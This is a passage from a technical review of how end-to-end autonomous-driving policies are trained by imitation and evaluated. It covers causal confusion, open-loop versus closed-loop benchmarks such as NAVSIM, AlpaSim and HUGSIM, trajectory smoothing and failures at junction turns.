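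Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network whose only input was 21 numbers giving the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. It received no images or laser scans, yet its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. VAD's predicted paths collided with other road users slightly less often (0.14% of cases versus 0.19%), but Zhai and colleagues note that this difference amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819.

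Zhai and colleagues also added the inputs one at a time. With only past positions and headings, the average error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then velocity to 0.35 m, and finally the command to 0.29 m. The last reduction is partly an artifact, because the command was derived from the car's future motion in the recording. It was "turn left" if the car would move more than 2 m to the left within three seconds. They call their network an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

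*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the past positions as well, because a human driver had produced them. It also measured how often a predicted path crossed the edge of the road, which the usual scores don't measure.

| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Paths across the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD with ego state | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
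| VAD with ego state and blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD without ego state | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Small network with ego state and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Going straight at the current speed gave a smaller average error than the planner VAD did without the ego state. Li and colleagues found that the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and continuing as before is usually correct there. The road-edge measure separates the planners better than average error does, because it penalizes a path that goes straight where the road bends.

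With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its average error rose by only 9 cm. This is the strongest evidence that a planner with cameras can also depend on the car's own motion. The images did matter in the harder cases, since collisions and road-edge crossings increased by more than half. Li and colleagues also halved the speed that VAD received, and the error rose to 3.19 m. This is weaker evidence, because any planner should predict a shorter path for a slower car. The planner's output did not move the car in any of these tests, so they show what the planners rely on but not how often the cars would crash. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still lists nuScenes among the common benchmarks but treats such scores as auxiliary.

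### Mistaking an effect for a cause

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain copying as a mistake about cause and effect. They imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, and the other sees only the windshield. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network that can see it learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly, and then fails on the road because the light comes on only after it has braked. The other network has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car. Their term for this is causal misidentification, now usually *causal confusion*, and its symptom is that more information leads to worse driving.

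To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of several simulated control tasks and video games. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In the game Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out recordings and the score in play.

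Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 instead of 0.99, where lower is better) but drove worse. It had 6.5 collisions on average instead of 3.4, and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the expert actually responds to. A state with n separate factors has 2^n possible subsets of causes, or 1,024 for ten factors. They train one network to work with any subset by hiding random factors during training. To choose a subset, they either let the network act with different ones and keep the one that earns the most reward, or ask an expert about the states in which the subsets lead to the most different actions. Asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than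 DAgger. Both approaches require a list of separate factors, which a camera image does not provide by itself.

Later methods use other clues to the causes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading factor, so it needs no trial runs during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues choose each demonstration's starting state and use the results to decide which factors to hide, though they tested this only on two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to guide the network toward the relevant parts of the image.

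### Is it a causal problem at all?

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis. In their view, copying is covariate shift made worse by feedback. A confounder, in the sense that would matter here, is a hidden variable that influences both the policy's input and the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues give that role to the previous state and action, but in their experiments nothing relevant is hidden. In that case

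P(a_t | do(s_t)) = P(a_t | s_t)

The left side is the expert's response when an experimenter puts the car into state s_t, and the right side is the expert's response when the car reaches that state in ordinary driving. If they are equal, the recordings contain the correct response to every state they cover. A sufficiently flexible network trained by behavior cloning on unlimited data covering all states would learn to ignore the dashboard light, because the data would include enough cases where the light is on and the road is clear. Actual recordings contain few such cases. The network's average error is small but concentrated in these cases, which become common when the network itself drives.

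Spencer and colleagues applied plain behavior cloning to seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. It came close to the expert on most of them. On a simulated two-legged walker, for example, it scored 5,349 to the expert's 5,496. It did worse on a four-legged walker, scoring 3,353 to the expert's 4,186. They also report that some published failures of behavior cloning, including those reported by de Haan and colleagues, largely disappeared with better optimization and different networks.

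This is a good argument about simulated tasks in which the policy's input contains everything that matters, but a car's camera can miss things that affect the driver's actions. If a driver waits for a pedestrian hidden from the camera by a truck, the best clue in the policy's input that the driver will stay stopped is that the car is already standing still. More recordings of the same kind would only reinforce the rule that a stopped car stays stopped. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden variable would cause poor driving even with unlimited data. Such variables are common when the expert is a program with perfect knowledge, as it was for Codevilla and colleagues. In a 2026 lecture summarized in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger lists reacting to hazards the policy can't see among the faults of such experts.

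The dispute matters because the two explanations lead to different remedies. A causal diagnosis suggests hiding the misleading input. Spencer and colleagues would keep it, because past actions also help a policy drive smoothly, and would instead change which examples count in training. How well that can work depends on whether the network can reproduce the expert's actions exactly and whether the expert ever visits the states that the policy reaches.

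The problem is *easy* if the network can reproduce the expert, because more data and a larger network then reduce the error toward zero, leaving nothing to compound. It is *hard* if the network can't reproduce the expert and the policy reaches states that the expert never visits. No processing of the recordings can then show how the expert would respond in those states. The extra cost can grow as T²ε, and the remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the new states, as DAgger does.

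Between these lies what they call the *Goldilocks* regime. The network is still imperfect, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so no state is more than C times as common in the policy's driving as in the expert's. Behavior cloning then satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

where u is again the largest extra cost of one wrong action. Suppose that standing at a green light makes up one frame in 1,000 of the expert's driving and one in 10 of the policy's. The ratio is 100. If this is the largest ratio and u is 10, the new bound is tighter than T²ε only for drives of more than 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds.

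Their method, ALICE, reduces the cost further by weighting each recorded example by its ratio. Frames of a car about to leave a green light would count 100 times as much as before, and waiting at red would no longer dominate the training. The ratios come from running the policy in a simulator, so ALICE needs a good simulator but no further help from the expert. Retraining changes how the policy drives, which changes the ratios, so ALICE has to alternate between estimating the ratios and retraining. The extra cost is then at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios.

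The stopped car fits this regime well, because every recorded driver has been briefly stopped at a green light. Late braking is closer to the hard regime, because careful drivers are almost never 10 m behind a stopping car at full speed. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real driving problems fall in the Goldilocks regime, but they did not demonstrate it. Behavior cloning did so well on their benchmarks that there was nothing left for ALICE to improve.

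### Adding the tempting inputs late

KE:SAI tackles copying through the order of training in its recipe, released in November 2026 as py123d_garage v0.2. The policy has 68 million parameters and learns from about 1,800 hours of public driving data. It receives a front-camera image, another from one second earlier and the car's speed. It can also receive up to three *target points* on the intended route, 40, 60 and 80 m ahead.

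Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns only to perceive its surroundings, for example by locating other vehicles, and receives neither the speed nor the target points. In the second, KE:SAI attaches a planner that receives the speed, and the policy learns to drive without route information. The third stage adds the target points and freezes the image-processing part so that it cannot lose what it has learned. By the time the speed becomes available, the network can already recognize a braking car ahead, so using the images is easier than it would have been at the start.

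The earlier image shows how the scene is moving, which the planner would otherwise have to guess from the speed. But two images taken a second apart also reveal the car's own motion, so the planner may again learn to copy it. *Fighting Copycat Agents* is about this situation, in which a policy infers its last action from a series of observations.

Policies can also take a shortcut by steering toward target points, which is easier than interpreting an image. KE:SAI observes that they do this even when the target point lies off the road, a tendency called *target-point bias*. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) found that the same shortcut helps policies recover from steering errors. For example, if a car is half a meter to the right of its route, a point 40 m ahead on the route lies about 0.7 degrees to its left, and steering toward the point reduces the offset. A correct route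 point allows this recovery because it stays where it is when the car drifts. The measured speed changes with every mistake the policy makes, so copying it preserves the error.

Target points help a policy recover only where steering straight at them keeps the car close to the correct path. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, the straight line to a point 40 m along the road passes almost 4 m inside the curve, which is more than the width of a lane. A policy that has learned to aim at target points may cut the corner there, even though it recovers well on a straight road.

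KE:SAI limits this dependence by removing each target point with a probability of 91% during the third stage. All three are missing in 0.91³, or 75%, of the training examples, so the planner usually has to plan without them. The points remain useful at a fork, where the image alone doesn't show which way to go. KE:SAI reports that the finished policy is competitive on six benchmarks, and that adding the points late works better than providing them from the start with the same amount of computing. This comparison supports the view that route points are themselves a shortcut, but it doesn't test the delayed speed input, because both versions of the planner receive it.

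Another approach, described in Geiger's lecture, is to place the points closer together so that they are safer to follow. Combining this with an expert that reacts only to what the policy can see sharply reduced traffic violations and collisions in CARLA without changing the network's design.

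## Can a test on recorded driving reveal the problem?

A small network without a camera can match camera-based planners on nuScenes because the test measures only how close a plan comes to the human driver's path. Later tests are harder to pass by copying past motion, and some place the car where the human driver never was.

| Test | Where the policy's views come from | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
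| Distance to the human path | Recorded frames | How far the plan is from the human's path |
| NAVSIM | One recorded frame | What happens if a car follows the plan for 4 seconds |
| NAVSIM, second version | One recorded frame, then rendered views near the human's later position | The same, from both starting points |
| Closed loop | Wherever the policy has driven | The whole drive |

### Distance to the human path

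The simplest measure is the average displacement error. A policy plans from a recorded frame, and the error is the mean distance between its planned positions p_i and the positions q_i that the human driver reached at the same times:

ADE = (1/N) · Σ ‖p_i − q_i‖

The measure counts every departure from the human path as an error. Suppose the human passed a parked van with 30 cm to spare. A plan that runs 40 cm closer hits the van, while a plan that leaves an extra meter of room is safe but has the larger error.

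The driving dataset and simulator nuPlan offers both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and their scores often disagree. The open-loop score combines errors in distance and heading. The closed-loop score rates collisions, progress and comfort while the planner drives for 15 seconds in simulation. According to the 2024 paper *NAVSIM*, Daniel Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that nuPlan's open-loop score favored learned planners, while rule-based planners did well in closed loop. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues later compared 83 planners in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and found almost no correlation between a planner's distance from the human path and its closed-loop score.

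A policy's plans can even be closer to the human path when it drives worse. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) let VaVAM, a policy built on a video-generating network, drive in a simulator. Its plans were a median of 1.2 m from the human path in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that it completed. This may be partly because a drive that ends early has less time to depart from the human's.

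### Four seconds from one frame

NAVSIM scores the consequences of a plan. The policy receives one moment of a recording, with images from up to eight cameras, the ego state and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. It may also use the previous 1.5 seconds of the recording. It then plans a path for the next 4 seconds. A program drives a simulated car along this path on a map, using a controller and the kinematic bicycle model, while other road users repeat their recorded motion. The policy gets no new images during those 4 seconds.

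The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, one half if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 if it leaves, which makes the whole score 0. EP is the car's progress as a share of what PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with exact map and traffic data, could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car is ever too few seconds away from a collision, and C measures comfort. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 92 on the usual 100-point scale.

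The NAVSIM team also removed frames that were too easy. Before filtering, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79 and the human driver scored 91. After filtering, they scored 22 and 95. On the standard test set, a network that received only the ego state and the command reached 65.6, while the best policies with sensors reached 84.0. Copying past motion still earns points on NAVSIM, but it no longer scores as well as using the sensors.

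In a comparison of 151 planners, PDMS agreed with nuPlan's closed-loop score better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. The agreement was weaker when the closed-loop drive lasted 15 seconds instead of 4, and when the planner planned 10 times a second instead of 2. Both changes give errors more chances to affect later plans, though a 4-second drive is also more similar to a 4-second test. *NAVSIM* warns that a high PDMS does not always mean a high closed-loop score, because the test leaves out compounding error.

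Learned policies have since nearly matched the recorded human drives, which have a PDMS of 94.8. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 for DrivoR, a policy that generates many candidate paths and picks one with a learned scorer, when it was trained with additional simulated data.

### Views from places the human did not go

Cao and colleagues developed the second version of NAVSIM, which adds views from places beside the human driver's path. They first turn each recording into a 3D scene from which a computer can render new camera images, a technique known as *neural reconstruction*. Before testing any policy, they choose positions around the point the human reached after 4 seconds. These positions are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on each side, and 5 m apart along the road. They give each position a plausible heading and recent motion, taken from similar human drives.

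The policy first plans from the real frame, and the simulation carries out that plan. The policy then plans from each rendered view, about 12 per scene on average. Views close to the place where its first plan ended count the most. If x̂ is that endpoint, x_i the position of view i, s_1 the score of the first plan and s_i the score from view i, then

w_i = exp(−‖x_i − x̂‖² / (2σ²))

final score = s_1 × (Σ w_i·s_i) / (Σ w_i)

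Cao and colleagues set σ² to 0.1. If the distances are in meters, a view at the endpoint gets a weight of 1, a view half a meter away gets 0.29, and a view one meter away gets 0.007.

Each plan receives an extended score, EPDMS, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

The new terms cover driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TL), lane keeping (LK) and a further measure of comfort (EC). The official version ignores any violation that the human driver also committed in that scene.

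This test reveals a weakness that recorded frames don't show. Cao and colleagues tried it on LTF, a camera-based policy trained only on real images. LTF scored 62.3 on the real frames and 61.0 on rendered images of the same places, so the rendering itself had little effect on the score. Its score fell to 44.2 on images rendered from the displaced positions.

Unfamiliar views don't explain that whole drop, because the displaced positions are also harder to drive from. PDM-Closed receives exact positions instead of images, yet its score for staying on the road fell from 98.8 to 90.6 between the two stages. LTF's fell by about the same amount, from 79.5 to 70.2. LTF declined more than PDM-Closed around other traffic. Its score for time to collision fell from 95.1 to 75.6, while PDM-Closed's fell from 93.5 to 86.6.

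The second stage also brings the test closer to closed-loop results. Across the 83 planners, the correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop score was 0.89 with both stages and 0.83 with one, so adding the second stage raised the share of variation the test accounted for from 70% to 80%. The two-stage test needed 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop drive needed 80. However, nuPlan's simulator has no camera images, so all 83 planners worked from exact map and traffic data. The correlation may be different for policies that use camera images. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict performance on real roads.

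In this test, a policy still makes only two plans in a row, and the second starts from a view prepared in advance. The test misses errors that take longer than 8 seconds to build up or that carry the car well beyond the prepared positions.

Many published scores for the second version leave out the displaced views because developers often compute EPDMS on the original test frames, which Cao and colleagues discourage. DrivoR scores 90.1 that way and 54.5 on the official two-stage test, which PDM-Closed led with 56.6 in March 2026. The official scenes are harder, and multiplying the scores from the two stages lowers the result further, so a policy that scores 74 in each stage ends up with about 55.

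### When the plan decides the next view

CARLA, a simulator for closed-loop tests, draws each new view with computer graphics. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark in CARLA, has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of traffic situations. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the benchmark's two main scores. The success rate is the share of routes the car finishes on time without a violation, and the driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

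Three newer benchmarks use neural reconstructions of real streets instead:

| | HUGSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test drives | 436, up to 100 s each | 433, 20 s each | 100, up to 100 s each |
| Steps per second | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Other traffic | Mostly scripted vehicles | Log replay | Log replay |
| Effect of a collision | Ends the drive | Score of 0 if the policy is at fault | The drive continues |

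AlpaSim's score is the easiest to calculate. A drive scores 0 if the policy causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from the corridor around the route. Otherwise the score is

min(p / 0.8, 1)

where p is the car's progress relative to the human driver's. A car that covers 60% of the human's distance without such a failure scores 0.75, and one that covers 80% gets full marks. HUGSIM's HD-Score multiplies the share of the route completed by the quality of the driving along it. In each step, a collision or a departure from the drivable area reduces the quality to zero, and otherwise it depends on time to collision and comfort. Odyssey's score, RouteDS, puts more weight on completing the route than on strict safety.

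### The same policies on both kinds of test

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, ran the same policies on NAVSIM and on all three of these simulators. They adapted their own policy, also called Lao Siji, from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, by training it partly on states from its own driving.

| Policy | NAVSIM (PDMS) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
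| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

DrivoR, the policy with the highest NAVSIM score, fails half of the AlpaSim drives outright. The policy py123d_garage scores five points lower than DrivoR on NAVSIM but more than twice as high on AlpaSim. Six policies are too few for a meaningful correlation, and Gao and colleagues don't calculate one. Still, among these six, the policy with the best NAVSIM score was a poor choice for all three simulators.

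One of the two policies at the top of the AlpaSim column, py123d_garage, almost certainly scored 0.774 without ever having trained on the results of its own steering, so a high score does not require closed-loop training. *Lao Siji* lists py123d_garage among the policies trained in closed loop, without naming a version. But KE:SAI, which developed it, states that version 0.2 learned only by imitating human driving, with no closed-loop fine-tuning. KE:SAI calls the stage that adds target points "posttraining", which may have caused the confusion. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues identify the version they tested as 0.2.0, and its scores are the same as those in the table, so both papers almost certainly used the same weights.

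Familiar scenery probably helped py123d_garage in AlpaSim. About 1,650 of the 1,800 hours in its training data come from the dataset behind the AlpaSim scenes, and another 7 hours come from AlpaSim's own training scenes. DrivoR was trained on NAVSIM's data, which come from nuPlan. But Odyssey's streets also come from nuPlan, and DrivoR did poorly there too.

py123d_garage also has the advantage of receiving target points on the route, while DrivoR receives only a turn command. Gao and colleagues also tested the checkpoint from before KE:SAI added the target points. It scored 0.668 on AlpaSim, 0.407 on HUGSIM and 30.7 on Odyssey, still above DrivoR on all three, though only slightly on Odyssey. Without the target points, the policy's AlpaSim score fell by 0.106, but its extended score on NAVSIM changed by less than half a point. The effect on NAVSIM is small because a plan that goes straight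 on where it should turn often stays on the road for 4 seconds.

Experiments with a single policy avoid the differences in training data. While developing Lao Siji, Gao and colleagues tested a group of variants, including one trained longer on human recordings. Of that group, this variant's plans came closest to the human path, but it also had the largest increase in drives where the car caused a collision or left the road.

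The gap also appears in rare emergencies. *LaWanle* cites NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical event. The best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, while a rule-based planner succeeded in 81%. Improvements in open-loop score did not reliably improve results on the benchmark. Another benchmark, modeled on Europe's official crash-avoidance tests, placed a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the car's way. Of two planners well known from nuScenes, UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%.

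### Plans that a car cannot carry out

Covariate shift and copying may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that part of it arises because many policies plan paths no car could follow. These policies output a series of waypoints, and training compares each waypoint separately with the human's position, without requiring the waypoints to form a drivable path.

Suppose a plan has six waypoints, half a second apart, on a straight road at constant speed. If one waypoint in the middle is 60 cm too far forward, the average displacement error grows by only 10 cm. But the car would have to speed up to reach that waypoint and then slow down at

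2 × 0.6 m / (0.5 s)² = 4.8 m/s²

to be on time for the next one. That is hard braking on an empty road, and it exceeds HUGSIM's limit of 4.05 m/s². In VaVAM's plans, 44% of the waypoints broke at least one of HUGSIM's limits on acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) or turning. In UniAD's, 16% did.

The problems were mostly in the middle of VaVAM's plans. Zhang and colleagues placed the car's outline at each waypoint and found that it overlapped another road user at 1.2% of the first waypoints, 8.2% of those 2.5 seconds ahead and 3.5% of the last ones. Their correction, endpoint-constrained optimization (ECO), therefore keeps the end of the plan and repairs the waypoints before it.

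ECO works between the policy and the controller and needs no training. It places the car's current position and two recent ones in front of the plan, holds these and the last waypoint fixed, and moves the other waypoints to minimize

3·S + 8·C + 0.05·D

S is the sum of the squared changes in the position and heading steps from one waypoint to the next, so it is small when the motion is smooth. C penalizes sharp turns, and D is the squared distance from the original plan. The low weight on D lets the waypoints move freely. A typical plan takes about 21 milliseconds to correct.

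| Policy and simulator | Original plans | With ECO |
|---|---|---|
| VaVAM, HUGSIM | 0.181 | 0.310 |
| UniAD, HUGSIM | 0.268 | 0.324 |
| LTF, HUGSIM | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| VAD, HUGSIM | 0.157 | 0.174 |
| DrivoR with simulated training data, HUGSIM | 0.346 | 0.362 |
| VaVAM, AlpaSim | 0.110 | 0.245 |
| DiffusionDrive, AlpaSim | 0.289 | 0.352 |

No one could have predicted these gains from the average displacement error. On a subset of 34 HUGSIM scenes, ECO changed VaVAM's error by 3 cm and raised its closed-loop score from 0.231 to 0.396. With ECO, UniAD's plans moved 3 cm further from the human path, but its score rose by 0.095.

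Zhang and colleagues used the same scenes to test which parts of the method matter. VaVAM's score dropped from 0.396 to 0.344 when they let the endpoint move, and from 0.396 to 0.369 when they fixed the first waypoint instead of the car's recent positions. Five other ways of smoothing the path with the same points fixed scored between 0.278 and 0.348, so even crude smoothing helped. They also gave HUGSIM's controller 1,500 pairs of original and corrected plans, each pair from the same starting state. With the corrected plans, the controller reached its limit on steering speed in 12.9% of steps instead of 20.1%.

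This is good evidence that the shape of a plan affects closed-loop scores, but part of the gain on HUGSIM comes from a smoother ride. VaVAM's comfort score there rose from 14 to 97, while its score for avoiding collisions rose only from 52 to 54. The improvements on AlpaSim are more convincing because it doesn't score comfort, though VaVAM left the road slightly more often there with ECO, in 29.7% of drives instead of 28.0%.

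The explanation also fits some policies much better than others. DrivoR's plans already respect most of the limits, and ECO added only 0.016 to its score, so unfollowable plans cannot explain much of the gap between its NAVSIM and closed-loop results. ECO raised VaVAM's score by 0.362 on HUGSIM's easy scenes, but by less than 0.03 on the hard and extreme ones. ECO still takes the car to the planned endpoint when that endpoint is in the wrong place.

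### What else affects a closed-loop score

The controller can matter more than the correction. Replacing one of AlpaSim's two controllers with the other raised VaVAM's score from 0.110 to 0.328 without any change to its plans. *Lao Siji*, by Gao and colleagues, describes one cause. AlpaSim's controller tries to reach each planned position on time and will steer the car to do so. If a plan requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, the controller turns the wheels and the car spins. This happened in 32 of the 433 drives when Lao Siji's plans went straight to the controller.

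Lao Siji normally uses a layer of hand-written rules to set the speed along the planned path. Without these rules, the policy scored 0.785, about the same as py123d_garage. Its lead in the table therefore comes from the rules, especially the one that keeps a distance from the car ahead. Without that rule, the number of drives in which it caused a front collision rose from 15 to 76. The scores reflect both the learned policies and the software around them.

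Some of that software had bugs. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues report that HUGSIM's controller followed an incorrectly converted heading. It also cut off each calculation after a twentieth of a second of real time, so the same drive could end differently on a busy computer. AlpaSim's scorer mismeasured the distance to the end of the drive. Gao and colleagues fixed these errors before running their tests.

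Log replay can wrongly fail cautious policies. Suppose a recorded car was 8 m behind the human driver's car as both pulled away from a junction. If the policy's car pulls away more slowly and falls 10 m behind the human's position, the recorded car hits it, because replayed cars don't react to the cars around them. When Gao and colleagues had Lao Siji stop exactly where the human stopped and wait as long as the human did, its score did not measurably improve. AlpaSim's scorer doesn't check traffic lights, so stopping earned no credit, and a late start could lead to a collision from behind.

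Replayed vehicles don't brake or move aside for a policy that drives ahead of the human's timing. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing, Lao Siji was ahead of it, typically by 2 seconds. Real drivers might have braked for it. It is less clear whether this changes the ranking of policies. On nuPlan, replacing log replay with simple reactive traffic had little effect on how well PDMS agreed with the closed-loop score.

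HUGSIM has the opposite problem, because much of its traffic is designed to cause trouble for the car being tested. It inserts vehicles into 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers to hit the car. A replay of the recorded human drive scores 0.88 in the scenarios without inserted vehicles and 0.15 in those with them. The replay can't dodge, so 0.15 is a poor measure of how a person would do, but the drop shows how strongly the inserted vehicles determine the score. WA-JEPA and py123d_garage score almost the same on HUGSIM even though WA-JEPA completes far more of the turns.

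Policies also tend to do best on the benchmark that their developers used, as the results on turns showed. Gao and colleagues chose Lao Siji's training recipe and speed rules using the same 433 AlpaSim scenes on which it scored 0.907, but it also came third in a public competition with hidden test scenes. On HUGSIM, which they did not use for training or selection, Lao Siji was level with WA-JEPA and py123d_garage.

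## At what point does a policy fail on a turn it can plan correctly?

A closed-loop score covers a whole drive, so it can obscure a policy's failures at a single maneuver. On HUGSIM, failed turns account for only 8 to 12% of the score that three leading policies lose. *LaWanle* therefore scored turns separately. Its benchmark has 269 left and right turns of about 90 degrees at ordinary junctions: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. A human driver completed each one in the original recording.

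Scoring starts 20 m before the junction and ends 5 m after it. A car fails if it causes a collision, leaves the road, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. It can still pass if it crosses a lane marking or runs a red light. Gao and colleagues tested six released policies, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan. They also tested their own policy, which matches Lao Siji in its training and its scores.

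| Turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| py123d_garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Lao Siji | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Other traffic explains few of these failures. In nine out of ten turns that the released policies failed, the car hit no other vehicle.

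### One plan and a whole turn

Four of the released policies also have NAVSIM scores: AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and py123d_garage. NAVSIM's test set contains 2,406 samples in which the human driver turns by at least 30 degrees within 4 seconds. Gao and colleagues counted a plan as a success if it turned at least half as far as the human, in the same direction, without colliding, violating a traffic light, leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction. The four policies succeeded in 86 to 95% of the samples. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, they passed between 9 and 68% of the turns, with WA-JEPA at both extremes.

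Part of the difference is that the NAVSIM samples are easier. In about half of them the car is already turning, and the policies almost always continue the turn. No sample requires a policy to drive through a whole junction while dealing with the results of its own steering.

Some closed-loop failures begin when the policy chooses a direction. WA-JEPA and DrivoR fail on HUGSIM mostly by not taking the turn. At T-junctions, changing the command from left to right changes WA-JEPA's plan by less than one degree. In its training data, the images and the car's motion usually showed which way the car would turn, so the model could predict the turn without using the command.

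DrivoR does respond to the command, but mainly at low speed. Human drivers slow down before they turn, while DrivoR's own driving brought it to the junctions it missed at a median of 8.6 m/s, and by then it no longer followed the command. Gao and colleagues repeated 110 missed turns with the speed reported to the policy set to 2 m/s. It then turned in 63 of the runs and passed 33 of them. When they instead raised the reported speed by the same amount, it passed one.

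### From the human's states and from its own

Other failures happen on turns that the policy does plan correctly. Gao and colleagues placed py123d_garage at the human driver's recorded positions in 14 AlpaSim turns and checked its plans inside the junction. They counted a plan as wrong if its point 2 seconds ahead left a 1 m corridor around the human's path without returning, or if it went straight where the path turned. From these positions, 4 or 5 of 182 plans (2 to 3%) were wrong, depending on whether the images were real or rendered. From states that the policy had reached by its own driving, 8 of 69 plans (12%) were wrong.

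This measures covariate shift directly, using the same policy and the same roads. However, the sample is small, and the second count comes from only 7 of the 14 turns. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found a similar shift in traffic when it compared the training data of SimLingo, a camera-based policy, with the policy's closed-loop drives on Bench2Drive. Times to collision were much shorter in the drives.

The policies can go wrong while the car is still close to the human's path. At the first wrong plan of a failed turn, the car was a median of 0.23 to 0.52 m from that path, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 m on turns without a failure. If sideways distance made a state unfamiliar, the distances should have been larger on the failed turns. A car can be exactly on the path and still point the wrong way, as the drifting car did at the start of its drift.

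### Eight starts for one turn

Gao and colleagues used HUGSIM to compare good and bad drives through the same junction. They started each policy eight times per turn. One start was 25 m before the junction with no offset. Six were at the same place but offset by 0.5 m sideways, 3 degrees in heading or 1 m/s in speed, each in both directions. The last was 40 m before the junction.

For most policies, the outcome varied between starts on 23 to 41% of the turns, and for AutoVLA it varied on 69%. Starts with an offset passed about as often as the start without one, so the offsets did not decide the outcome. The policies had corrected the heading and speed offsets by the time they were 10 m from the junction, but between a fifth and a half of the sideways offset remained when they entered it, or two thirds for AutoVLA.

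Ten meters before the junction, the car in four out of five starts pointed within 2 degrees of its heading in the passing starts for the same turn, but two out of five of those starts still failed. Gao and colleagues then paired each failing start with a passing one. Before the junction entry, the failing car had the larger heading error in 42 to 63% of pairs, which is close to chance. Five meters past the entry, it had the larger error in 82% of pairs.

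The car's state at the entry does matter for some policies. UniAD and Lao Siji tended to enter further to the side of the path on turns they failed than on turns they completed. DrivoR tended to enter closer to the path on turns it failed, though this comes from only 10 turns. On completed turns, the median errors at the entry were still 2 to 6 degrees in heading and 0.27 to 0.65 m sideways, depending on the policy. A heading error of a few degrees is therefore common even when the turn succeeds, and successful and failed turns differ in whether the policy corrects it in the junction.

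These comparisons cover few places. *HUGSIM* (2024) describes a simulator with more than 70 sequences from four driving datasets, but its 99 turns in LaWanle are at 22 places, 15 of them from the KITTI-360 dataset. Scenarios at the same place have the same road and differ only in the inserted traffic. Lao Siji passes 69% of the starts in scenes from the Waymo dataset and 45% of those from KITTI-360, so a different mix of places would change its result.

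### Turning the car

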